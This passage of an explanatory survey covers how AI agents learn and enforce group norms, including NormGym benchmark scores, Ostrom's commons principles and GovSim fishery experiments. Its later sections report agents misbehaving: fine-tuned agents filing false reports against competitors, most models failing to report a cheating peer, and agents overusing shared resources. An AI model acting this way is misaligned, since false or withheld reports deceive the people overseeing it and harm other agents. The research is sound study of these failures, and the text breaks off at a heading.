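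The researchers could not establish why continued training did harm. One possible explanation is that once a norm succeeds and agents stop doing what the group punishes, the record contains no new examples of that behavior, and a neural network may forget what it is no longer trained on. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but if the group later changes its norm, the agents' motive to punish will still be based on the old record.

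The method suits agents with different owners because they need to share only their sanctions, not their programs or rewards. People could contribute too, for example by honking at a self-driving car. But everyone has to know which acts are sanctions, and the researchers build this knowledge into the game. In other settings, an act that looks like a sanction may not be one. A driver might honk just to warn of danger, and B might refuse to lend its nets on the lake because they are torn.

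The classifier also takes only one picture as input, so it can learn only norms whose violation leaves a visible trace, such as an agent's colour. It could not learn a ban on fishing twice in one week unless the picture showed that a boat had already been out.

### Keeping probabilities over candidate rules

An agent can instead start with a list of possible rules and work out how well each explains what it sees. Suppose F, the newcomer on the lake, knows that one of two rules is in force. Rule A closes the north bay and rule B closes the south bay. (The letters here stand for rules, not boats.) F considers them equally likely. Under rule A, the group sanctions a boat that enters the north bay with probability 0.9. Under rule B, it does so only by mistake, with probability 0.05. F then watches the north bay and uses Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how probable it makes the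 observation:

```
One sanctioned entry:
  P(rule A) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.947

Three unsanctioned entries instead:
  likelihood under rule A:  0.1³  = 0.001
  likelihood under rule B:  0.95³ = 0.857
  P(rule A) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.857) = 0.001
```

Tolerated behaviour is therefore evidence too. If F saw the sanctioned entry and then the three tolerated ones, the probability of rule A would fall from 95% to about 2%, and F would conclude that the sanction had probably been a mistake. F learns all this without entering the bay.

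The calculation assumes that a warden observes every entry. If a warden observes only one in five, the chance of a sanction falls to 0.18 under rule A and 0.01 under rule B. One sanctioned entry still raises the probability of rule A to 0.947, because the ratio between the two chances is unchanged. But three unsanctioned entries alone now lower it only to 0.36. Where monitoring is poor, a newcomer should pay attention to sanctions but not infer much from their absence.

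In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) applied this approach to a list of 68 rules, without using sanctions. Their learner assumes that the other agents pursue their own interests but also follow a shared set of norms, so if those agents repeatedly pass up something they want, a norm may explain it.

The learner calculates the value *Q* of each action with and without a given norm, and assumes that the others choose actions with probabilities proportional to *e*^*Q*. Suppose an agent can take an apple from a neighbour's land or walk past it. Taking the apple is worth 1 without a norm against it and 0 with one, since a violation carries a penalty of 1. Walking past is worth 0 in both cases. The agent would walk past 27% of the time without the norm and 50% of the time with it. Each time the learner sees it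 walk past, the learner's odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of about 1.9.

The learner gave each rule an initial probability of 5% and followed the rule once its probability reached 95%. This requires the odds to rise from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361, which would take ten observations in the apple example.

In the main experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents in a simulated orchard beside a river. The experienced agents followed up to five norms, such as not taking apples from others' land and cleaning the river when it was more than 30% polluted. These are averages over 13 runs with all five norms in force:

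| | After 75 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the real norms that the learner accepted | 25% | 83% |
| Share of the accepted rules that were real | 47% | 32% |

Oldenburg and Tan compare the 300 steps with the millions that earlier reinforcement learners needed. But their learner started with a list that contained the right answers and with a fairly accurate model of how the others planned. It also did much more computation per step.

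The learner's main weakness was accepting too many rules. The averages imply that it accepted roughly four real norms and nine false ones. One false rule prohibited moving when the river was more than 55% polluted. The other agents had never moved in those conditions, but only because they cleaned the river before it got that dirty. The learner also updated the probability of each rule separately, whereas in F's calculation, evidence for one rule lowered the probability of the other. If a cleaner always acts at 30% pollution, rules that require cleaning at 40% or 50% also fit its behaviour, so the learner could accept all of them.

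The learner made the opposite mistake with an obligation that was hard to meet. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaners in apples, but had to chase the cleaners around the orchard to pay them. Even after 300 steps, the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 40%, because it treated failed attempts as evidence that the norm didn't exist.

In a further experiment, six agents died one at a time, and a newcomer that did not know the norms replaced each of them. Agents passed on the prohibition on eating too many apples even when each lived for only 50 steps, but they lost the obligations even when each lived for 600. A newcomer had only one other agent from which to learn the duties of its role, and agents sometimes dropped a duty halfway because every ten steps they reconsidered which norms to follow.

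Oldenburg and Tan gave their agents an internal penalty for violating any norm the agents believed in. The experiments therefore show how an agent can learn what the norms are, but not why an agent with a selfish owner would follow them. They suggest adding sanctions, which would give agents both evidence of a norm and a motive to comply.

A newcomer can also infer which authority the community follows. In *Normative Modules* (2024), agents built on language models hear an institution announce which crop to harvest, and they criticise one another for harvesting the wrong one. The institution may have no authority in the community. A newcomer reasonably followed the institution when only one other agent was present, but with more agents to observe, it learned to ignore an institution that the community ignored. This could save a newcomer a great deal of time, because once it knows whose rules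 the community enforces, it can look them up.

### Fifty arbitrary norms

Language models have read about many human norms, so good behaviour in a familiar setting does not show that they can learn a new one. Li and colleagues built NormGym to test this with norms that a model is unlikely to know, because the researchers made them deliberately arbitrary:

| Type | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
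| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two consecutive turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step to the left, then straight away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | At most two agents may be in a marked zone |

A newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, pursuing its goals among agents controlled by simple programs. At least one of these agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. Anyone who violates the norm immediately gets a red cross that everyone can see. After each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is.

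The test then holds the newcomer's final belief fixed and runs six episodes for each norm, three in the café and three in another place. The shortest route to the goals always violates the norm. An episode succeeds only if the newcomer reaches both goals within 100 steps without any violation, so the newcomer cannot succeed by standing still.

| | Success in the café | Success in a new place | Goals reached in the café |
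|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

Three other small models succeeded in at most 1.3% of episodes. The larger models could do the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol could follow most of the norms once it knew them, so its main difficulty was finding out the norm. The larger models also lost only a few points in new places, which suggests that what they had learned did not depend on the café's layout.

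The study reports only the best human result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 randomly chosen norms, so about four people tried each one. If each person had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time, so the average person may have done worse than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues used the human results only to check that people could solve the tasks, and the results do not support a stronger claim.

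The models' beliefs improved mostly in the first 50 steps. After that, the models kept violating norms and receiving sanctions but learned little more. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after those of others, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay more than six cells away from members of other groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without a sanction, but abandoned the belief only after receiving a sanction itself. Every violation in NormGym brings a sanction, so the first of those 173 moves was enough to disprove the rule.

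How the researchers presented the evidence may explain part of this difference. The prompt stated a model's own sanctions in words, while the sanctions of others appeared only as crosses in the picture. The models also had a detailed memory of only the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps with sanctions. A model could hardly learn from compliant behaviour that was no longer in its memory. A test with the same written record for everyone would show how much of the weakness lies in the models.

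Like Oldenburg and Tan's learner, the models accepted too many rules. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. Claude Opus 5 still had the best overall score, probably because an unnecessary rule does no harm in the test unless it keeps the agent from its goals. In a real café, such rules could make a robot a nuisance, for example by making it avoid half the room for no reason.

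A newcomer might also succeed by copying the others without understanding the norm. To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol could tell a norm from a mere regularity, Li and colleagues took eight norms it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still succeeded every time with six of the norms. With one of the other two, it seems to have taken the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing.

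### Training a small model to learn norms

Li and colleagues also tried to train the missing skill into Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that anyone can download. They used 33 norms for training and tested the model on the other 17, always within the same type of norm. They compared four exercises:

| Exercise | Success in the café | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
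| Choose a permissible action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judge whether another agent's action violates the norm | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choose actions and judge others | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The combined exercise worked best, but the evidence is limited because its 13.7% success rate represents only seven successes in 51 episodes, three for each of 17 norms. Part of the gain may also come from better navigation, since the model reached nearly twice as many goals as before.

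The model did improve at the exercises themselves, judging others' actions correctly in 83.6% of cases after the combined training, up from 53.4% before any training. But when it had to learn a new norm in the café, it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others. It had learned to recognise violations but not to use them as evidence. The study did not test larger models, which might benefit more.

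NormGym is also simpler than most real communities. The norm never changes, and every sanction is public and immediate. On the lake, by contrast, a violator receives a smaller quota next season and has to work out which of its many trips caused the reduction. *SCENE* (2026) introduces a test with less obvious sanctions. An agent joins a group chat with a hidden norm, for example that friends respond to bad news with jokes instead of sympathy. If the agent breaks the norm, the others may ignore it, gossip about it or turn its remark into a joke, and it has to recognise these reactions as disapproval.

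### Learning unjust norms

An agent that learns whatever norms its community enforces with sanctions will also learn unjust ones. NormGym contains a harmless version of this problem. In seven of its 50 norms, what an agent may do depends on agents' social groups, which their shirt colours indicate. Under one of these norms, orange agents must leave by the left door, green agents by the bottom door and blue agents by the right door. A newcomer that learns this gets full marks, but the same ability would help it fit into a community that segregated people.

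A community can adopt a norm that none of its members prefer. In Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game, some groups settled on blue, although every agent preferred either red or green. An average berry is worth 1.5 points in an all-red field and 1 point in an all-blue one. But if agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn this pattern and the extra rewards reinforce it. The researchers warn that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

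It could also make uneven enforcement worse. Suppose the group on the lake rebukes 80% of small boats that land a large catch but only 10% of large boats that do the same. An accurate classifier would predict 0.8 for small boats and 0.1 for large ones. The extra reward depends only on whether the prediction reaches 0.5, so an agent gains 0.2 by rebuking a small boat and loses 0.4 by rebuking a large one. If nothing else affected their choice, the agents would end up rebuking every small boat and no large one.

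One reply is that an agent can know a norm without following it. It may need to understand an unjust norm to warn its owner about it or to avoid helping enforce it. Oldenburg and Tan's model separates the two, with one number for how probable a norm is and another for how much the agent minds violating it. A designer could set the second number to zero for norms that discriminate. In Vinitsky and colleagues' design, by contrast, agents punish because they predict that others will.

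Someone still has to decide which norms an agent should refuse to follow. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish the technical problem of implementing constraints in AI systems from the problem of choosing those constraints. They examine the case for letting the people affected decide rather than deferring to experts. Better methods for inferring norms would help with the technical problem but would not settle who should decide.

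*Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) argues that static documents such as constitutions are not enough and that AI systems should be able to adapt as human normative systems change. This is a good reason not to rely only on a fixed list of forbidden norms, since the people who write it cannot foresee every local norm and may themselves be wrong. But it does not answer the objection, because a community's shared judgements can also be unjust, and its sanctions mainly reflect the views of those with the power to punish.

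Agents could combine the two by learning local norms within limits that a wider institution sets. If a court had banned the double standard on the lake, an agent that recognised the court's authority could refuse to enforce it. The agent might still face sanctions from its neighbours for refusing, and this approach would not help if the court were unjust.

These limits also require someone to find out what the agent has learned. If F keeps a list of probable rules, its owner can find the rule that only small boats must avoid large catches and delete it. If F uses a classifier instead, the same rule is spread over thousands of numerical weights, and the owner might notice it only after F has rebuked many small boats.

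## Norms for shared resources

The agents on the lake have so far disapproved of large catches without agreeing on how large is too large. The answer depends on how fast the fish multiply. Suppose the lake can hold 1,000 fish, and a stock of *N* fish grows each year by this amount:

```
growth = 0.4 × N × (1 − N/1000)
```

The stock grows slowly when it is small, because few fish breed, and when the lake is nearly full, because the young find little food. With either 100 or 900 fish, growth is only 36 a year. Growth peaks at a stock of 500, where it is 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 fish a year. The five agents can therefore take 100 fish a year, or 20 each, and still have a stock of 500 the next year.

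### Thirty fish instead of twenty

If each agent takes 30 fish, the stock changes as follows, rounded to whole fish:

| Year | Stock at the start | Growth | Catch | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 150 | 450 |
| 2 | 450 | 99 | 150 | 399 |
| 3 | 399 | 96 | 150 | 345 |
| 4 | 345 | 90 | 150 | 285 |
| 5 | 285 | 82 | 150 | 217 |
| 6 | 217 | 68 | 150 | 135 |
| 7 | 135 | 47 | 150 | 32 |
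| 8 | 32 | 12 | 44 | 0 |

By the end of the eighth year, each agent has caught about 219 fish, compared with 160 if they had all kept to 20 a year. Agents who keep to 20 do not have the larger total catch until the eleventh year. Overfishing is also hard to detect early from the stock's growth, which is still 96 fish a year after two years of overfishing.

Suppose A takes 30 while the others keep to 20. In the first year, A gains 10 fish and the stock falls to 490. This reduces the next year's growth from 100 to 99.96, a loss too small for any agent to notice. But if A continues, the five take 110 fish a year from a lake that never produces more than 100. The stock falls to 387 after ten years, and in the twenty-second year it can no longer supply the catch.

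By then A has caught 630 fish instead of 420. An agent that took 20 a year from a healthy lake would catch up in year 32, so a patient owner would regret emptying the lake. But if fish prices stay the same and the owner can invest the proceeds at 6% a year, emptying the lake is more profitable. At 5%, taking 20 a year is slightly more profitable.

A's restraint achieves little if the others overfish. If the other four take 30 each, A can delay the end of the fishery by only one year by keeping to 20.

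A quota of 20 also leaves no margin for error, because it uses all the growth the lake can produce. With a quota of 18, the stock would rise to about 658. If one agent then took 10 fish too many every year, the stock would fall back towards 500 but not below it. Each agent would give up two fish a year for this margin.

### Ostrom's design principles

Many economists concluded from this kind of reasoning that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a government takes control or someone owns it. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, used field studies to show that there is another possibility. Communities in countries such as Spain, Switzerland and Japan had managed shared resources under rules they made themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared institutions that lasted with others that failed and identified eight design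 principles. The table follows the summary by three computer scientists, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, and adds examples from the lake:

| Principle | On the lake |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | The group lists who may fish and in which waters |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | The quota falls after a poor breeding season |
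| 3. Users take part in changing the rules | All five agents vote on the quota |
| 4. Monitoring by users or by people accountable to them | The agents inspect one another's catches |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | A violator gets a warning, then a smaller quota, then expulsion |
| 6. Fast, cheap ways to resolve conflicts | A can contest a sanction at the jetty the same day |
| 7. Outside authorities respect the users' rules | The national ministry does not overrule the quota |
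| 8. Nested institutions | The group belongs to a council for the whole river |

The ocean project sets its boundaries through roles. In *The Uses of Norms*, Singh, Arrott and colleagues describe the qualifications a newcomer needs for each role.

One of Ostrom's cases is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which the ecologist Fikret Berkes had studied. About 100 fishers worked there, and in the early 1970s they fought over the best places to set their nets. After more than a decade of trial and error, they settled on a list of named sites, spaced so that nets at one site would not block fish from reaching the next. Every September, the fishers drew lots for their starting sites. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January and one site west every day until May, so everyone got a turn at the good sites.

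Monitoring this rotation takes almost no extra effort. If A sets its nets at a good site on B's day, B will arrive to find A there and will have a reason to object, because A has taken B's place. The system therefore largely avoids free riding on enforcement. According to Ostrom, violations were few, and the fishers easily dealt with them at the local coffeehouse.

Ostrom explains that the first sanction can be light because most users are willing to comply as long as they believe that others do too. A small penalty reminds the violator of the rule and shows everyone else that somebody is watching. A heavy fine may only create resentment in someone who broke the rule because of an unusual problem. Sanctions increase with repeated violations, so a user who keeps breaking the rule still faces a serious loss.

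The principles describe what lasting institutions had in common, which doesn't show that a new group will succeed by copying them. Members who already trust one another may find it easier both to adopt such rules and to preserve the resource. A simulation can help because the experimenter can add one principle at a time to otherwise identical groups.

### Principles as rules for software

Pitt and colleagues wrote the first six principles in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold at a given time from the events that have happened. Their agents draw on a common pool. A "head" allocates resources, a "gatekeeper" admits new members and a "monitor" checks what members take. Under one rule, an agent has the power to demand resources only if it is a member, has not yet made a demand in this round and is not under a sanction. The head is obliged to respond to a valid demand.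 A sanctioned agent's demand has no effect, but the agent can still physically take from the pool, so the system relies on enforcement rather than regimentation.

Other rules let members vote on how to share the resource. When the pool is full, agents usually vote for a queue, in which each gets what it asks for until the supply runs out. When the pool is low, they vote for equal rations. Voting combines the second and third principles because the users themselves adapt the rule to local conditions.

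The simulations had 100 members and 20 outsiders, and the pool held up to 10,000 units. Its refill rate changed every 50 steps. A member lost the power to make demands for five steps after a first reported offence, ten after a second and 15 after a third, and then faced expulsion. A member could appeal, and the head withdrew the sanction if nobody had reported the member in the previous 30 steps.

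With members who all obeyed, the first three principles were enough for the pool to last all 500 steps in every one of 100 trials. The researchers then made half the members take up to 20% more than their allocation and had some members take the wrong amount by mistake:

| Principles in force | Total use, in thousands of units | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 765 | Four in five pools ran dry before step 140 |
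| 1 to 4 | 1,000 | Few pools ran dry, but institutions expelled well over half their members |
| 1 to 5 | 1,537 | No pool ran dry, and many more members stayed |
| 1 to 6 | 1,581 | Very few pools ran dry, and still more members stayed |

Agents could have used at most about 2,002,000 units. Monitoring without graduated sanctions saved most pools but expelled many members for honest mistakes. Graduated sanctions gave members a chance to improve, and appeals corrected some mistaken sanctions. A few agents also appealed successfully after deliberate violations, which may be why some pools were depleted again.

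Monitoring had a cost of its own. Each check of a member used 50 units from the pool, so checking 10 of 100 members used 500 units a step, about an eighth of what the pool could supply on average. In runs without honest mistakes or graduated sanctions, total use in thousands of units was:

| | No monitoring | 1% of members checked | 10% of members checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members obey | 1,987 | 1,829 | 405 |
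| Half take too much | 606 | 734 | 1,306 |

The right level of monitoring depends on how many members violate the rules. Frequent checks on everyone ruined a group of honest members, but a group with many violators needed them. A group may be unable to discover how many violators it has without monitoring, and Pitt and colleagues list this as a problem for future work.

They conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions. Their simulations support a narrower claim, because the fourth principle did harm in a group of honest members. They also added the principles in a fixed order, left out the eighth, and met the seventh only by not including an outside authority. The simulated monitors never make mistakes or lie, and the program makes violators reconsider their behaviour after a sanction. The results therefore show how the rules work together when sanctions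 have the intended effect.

### Learners that emptied an orchard

Agents without any of these rules may still discover ways to protect a resource. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained 12 simple reinforcement learners to collect apples in a simulated orchard. A picked apple could grow back only if others remained within two squares. The chance of regrowth per step was 1% with one or two apples nearby, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more. If the agents picked a patch bare, nothing grew there until the next episode.

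Any agent could also hit another with a beam that removed the target from the game for 25 steps. Using the beam brought no direct reward or penalty, but it took time the agent could have spent picking.

The group went through three phases:

- For about 900 episodes, the orchard stayed healthy and the harvest was close to the highest it would ever reach. The agents began by moving at random and gradually learned to head for places with more apples. They found no use for the beam and learned to leave it alone.
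- They then became so good at picking that they stripped the orchard halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
- After about 1,500 episodes, they began to use the beam against rivals when apples were scarce, and later even when apples were plentiful. With fewer agents picking at any time, the orchard recovered and the harvest slightly exceeded its original level.

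When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents depleted the orchard much more often. Agents had used the beam to remove competitors, which incidentally reduced the pressure on the orchard. They were not enforcing a norm, because they did not single out agents that picked too much.

In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents had the beam. It learned to guard a small territory, where it kept the apples growing, while the other 11 stripped the rest of the orchard. When all agents had the beam and walls divided the orchard, the first to learn how to guard an entrance could take most of the harvest for a long time, and on one map with a particularly fertile corner, the others never caught up.

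Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error alone can sometimes protect a shared resource. Their learners were small neural networks from early in this research, and they could not talk or make agreements. The study remains useful because it shows that better learning can make a group worse off. Measuring only how skilfully each agent picked apples would not have revealed the approaching collapse.

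### A reward for helping the worst-off

Protecting a resource does not ensure that everyone gets a fair share of it. An agent that learns norms from its neighbours may also learn to exploit the weakest of them. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) addressed this by having learners judge their behaviour by maximin, the principle of favouring the option that is best for whoever has least. The philosopher John Rawls defended this principle.

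In their simulations, four agents gather berries. In the version with the clearest results, each has its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. An agent can eat a berry or throw it to another agent. Every agent sees the others' well-being, defined as how long each could survive on its health and the berries it carries.

After each action, the agent compares the lowest well-being in the group with the lowest level before the action. It receives an extra reward of 0.4 if the lowest level has risen, and loses 0.4 if it could have raised that level but did something else. The agent applies this sanction to itself, similar to satisfaction or guilt. These agents earn 0.8 instead of 1 for finding or eating a berry, to keep the comparison with ordinary learners fair. All agents earn 0.5 for throwing a berry to another.

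The researchers averaged the results over 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps:

| | Ordinary learners | Learners with maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Inequality of well-being (0 = equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Berries eaten by all agents | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The agents with maximin more often followed norms such as throwing a berry when they were healthy and a neighbour was not. This halved the inequality in well-being. The two differences in berries eaten could be due to chance, and the gain in survival was less than one step.

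The fixed reward has some odd effects. If two agents are equally badly off, helping only one of them does not raise the lowest level, so the helper gets no extra reward. An agent also gets the same 0.4 for a tiny improvement as for a large one.

The experiment tests how agents share a harvest, but not whether they preserve the stock. Whenever an agent eats a berry, another grows somewhere on the grid, so the agents cannot exhaust the supply by eating. On the lake, an agent that followed only maximin might give fish to a hungry neighbour every year until none were left. To prevent this, it would also have to count future well-being and know how today's catch affects it.

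### Language models on a shared lake

Language models can make that calculation in words and discuss it with one another. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a simulation called GovSim to test whether they do. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, each agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then learn what everyone caught and talk with one another. After that, the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and for factories that pollute a river.

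The agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, from a full lake forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, which is less than their combined catch of 60. Both collapse and recovery are much faster than on the lake with 1,000 fish. After one month at 12 tons each, the agents could restore the lake to 100 tons by taking 6 each the next month.

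The researchers ran each model five times in each version and counted how often the resource lasted all 12 months:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

These scores are for models from early 2024. Most failures came in the first month or two, before any agent could have learned from a decline. Models that did well in GovSim also tended to do well on separate questions about how much each agent could safely take. Piatti and colleagues therefore attribute the failures mainly to poor reasoning about long-term consequences rather than greed.

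Communication helped the four best models. Without discussion, agents overused the resource by 22%. In discussion, agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level. About 54% of their statements were negotiation, 45% exchanged information, and only about 1% were excuses or punishment. Agents that had caught too much usually avoided the subject. The groups that succeeded thus relied far more on agreements than on sanctions.

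The researchers also tested a form of moral reasoning called universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. With this addition, on average, groups survived four months longer and each agent harvested 29 more units.

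This is a large effect, but the sentence also gave the agents the exact sustainable amount. A model that could not calculate that amount would benefit from being given it, even if the moral question had no effect on its behavior. *Theory of Scene*, a later study of coordination, leaves the sentence out of its version of GovSim because the sentence supplies reasoning that the agents should produce themselves. Asking agents to imagine everyone acting as they do, without telling them the sustainable amount, could separate the two effects.

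The agreements were also fragile. In a further test with GPT-4o, a fifth agent joined the other four after three months, instructed to maximise its own profit and unaware of what had happened before. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average harvest per agent fell from 66 units to 35. In some runs, the newcomer took a lot at first and then reduced its catch after the others talked to it, but in others cooperation collapsed.

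### Harder versions of GovSim

Today's models are far more capable than those of early 2024, so the scores above are mainly of historical interest. GovSim's code and prompts are public, so newer models may have been trained on material about it, and that would make higher scores hard to interpret. Researchers have since changed both the agents and the game. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that agents in a similar repeated game preserved the resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences.

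*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents write the rules of their fishery. The agents propose rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can penalise an agent for an excessive catch, move fish between agents or expel a member. The study uses three fisheries. One has more than enough fish for all five agents, one has just enough, and one cannot support them all by fishing.

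Agents proposed rules that would have saved the group, including rules for removing members, and then voted those rules down. Longer reasoning helped to some extent, as did a treasury that the researchers had stocked in advance.

If a group refuses to expel a member to save the rest, a survival rate would count the refusal as a failure. But the group has not simply failed to cooperate, since people might also reject such a rule. The same study found that some agents sacrificed themselves or others while expressing ethical concerns, and that researchers could steer this tendency. Designers therefore have to decide what agents should do when restraint cannot save everyone, and calculating the sustainable catch more accurately would not settle that question.

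*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) points to experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they would have lost nothing by coordinating. An agent that understands how a shared resource grows also understands how much it can gain by exceeding its quota alone.

### Stocks that nobody can count

Agents in GovSim know exactly how many fish are in the lake. Suppose the five agents on the larger lake can only estimate the stock to within 10%. If A takes 30 fish a year and the others take 20 each, the stock takes five years to fall from 500 to 449. The group might notice nothing until then, and would still not know whether A had cheated or the fish had bred poorly.

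Agents that know the stock can also adopt a safer rule. If each may take 4% of the fish in the lake each year, each agent's quota is 20 when the stock is 500 and falls as the stock declines. If A took 6% instead, the stock would settle at 450. A would get 27 fish a year and the others 18 each, so A's cheating would hurt the others without emptying the lake. But if the group overestimated the stock, the rule would let everyone take too much.

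The growth rate matters just as much. If the true rate were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the lake would produce at most 75 fish a year, and five agents that each took 20 a year would empty it in the thirteenth year without violating the norm. GovSim's instructions to its agents state that the stock doubles. Perolat and colleagues' learners had no such information, and learned to protect the apples only after hundreds of episodes in which they stripped the orchard. Each episode began with a full orchard, whereas a real lake would not refill after being emptied.

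The pool in Pitt and colleagues' simulations refills from outside by an amount that does not depend on how much the agents have left. Their results therefore apply better to water or electricity than to fish, whose growth depends on the remaining stock. The fishers at Alanya could rotate their boats among sites without knowing the size of the stock or its growth rate. Their rule prevented fights over sites but did not limit the total catch.

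Agreement is also easier when the agents are equal. In GovSim, everyone has the same needs and rights, so 10 tons each is an obvious solution. Suppose A's owner needs 25 fish a year to cover their costs, while the others need only 10. Under an equal quota of 20, A would have to leave the lake or cheat. The group could allow A 28 fish and the others 18 each, which also adds up to 100, but the others would have to accept that A's higher costs entitle it to more. An owner who expected this might exaggerate their costs.

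Agents can differ in power as well as in need. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* adds games in which one agent has the right to take everything that remains of a shared resource. Agents that preserve the resource when they have equal power may fail to do so in these games, because the others gain nothing by leaving some of it if one agent can take it all.

GovSim also announces every agent's true catch each month, so a violation is never in doubt. On the lake, however, A could catch 30 fish and report 20, and the group would find out only if another agent noticed and was willing to tell the others.

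## Enforcement when agents report one another

On a lake with five boats, B may notice that A has caught more fish than it reported, but in a large open system nobody can notice everything. Suppose an online market has 10,000 agents, and a trusted program takes one minute to check what one agent did that day. Checking every agent would take about 167 hours of computing a day. If the operator checked only agents that others had reported, and these were 1% of the total, it would take less than two hours.

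Some systems have no operator that could watch everyone. In *Governing Agents on the Web*, Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues (2023) point out that open multi-agent systems, like the Web, ideally have no single point of control. Their example is the allocation of donated organs. A hospital must not accept an organ for a patient if it has already received an offer of a better match. If it violates this norm, the institution that runs the scheme may reject its future requests. Hospitals may be tempted to give the institution false information to improve their chances. A hospital that complains about another may be right, but it also has a motive to lie because it is competing for the same organs.

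An agent gives up less by reporting a violation than by sanctioning it. B lost the use of a winch when it refused to lend A its nets, but to report A, B only has to send a message, and somebody else carries out the sanction. This reduces free riding on enforcement but creates a new problem when A and B are competitors, because B may gain from A's removal whether or not A has done anything wrong.

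Agents may also fail to report a peer's violation. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a randomized experiment, placed AI agents in teams with a peer that cheated. In their final report, 29.0% of the agents mentioned the cheating, or 31.0% if they expected an auditor, a difference that could be due to chance. Reporting rates differed much more between models. Two Claude models reported the peer in 87% to 97% of cases, and the other models in at most 20%. The number of reports a platform receives may therefore depend heavily on which models the agents' owners have chosen.

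### Competitors that can report one another

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when competing language-model agents can report one another. They simulated three environments:

| | Agents | Source of reward | Norms based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-media marketing | 16 to 64 | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbot services | 16 to 64 | Beating another agent's answer in a vote of five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
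| Fishery | 4 to 20 | Fish caught | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds. In every round, an agent could report others and give a reason. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing from then on.

Half the agents in each population were disposed to break norms. Ye and Steinhardt produced these agents by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned marketing, chatbots or fishing. They fine-tuned the good agents on sound advice and secure code. In other runs, they used prompts of three strengths instead of fine-tuning. The mildest told the bad agents to win at all costs, and the strongest explicitly told them to misuse reporting.

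The bad agents broke more norms, as intended, and also misused the reporting system. In marketing and chatbot services, a much larger share of the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were false, although nobody had trained or told them to make false reports. Ye and Steinhardt first tested a platform that removed every reported agent. In these two environments, it removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. A second family of models produced the same pattern. The rate of false reports hardly changed with the number of competitors.

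### Why reports in the fishery were mostly accurate

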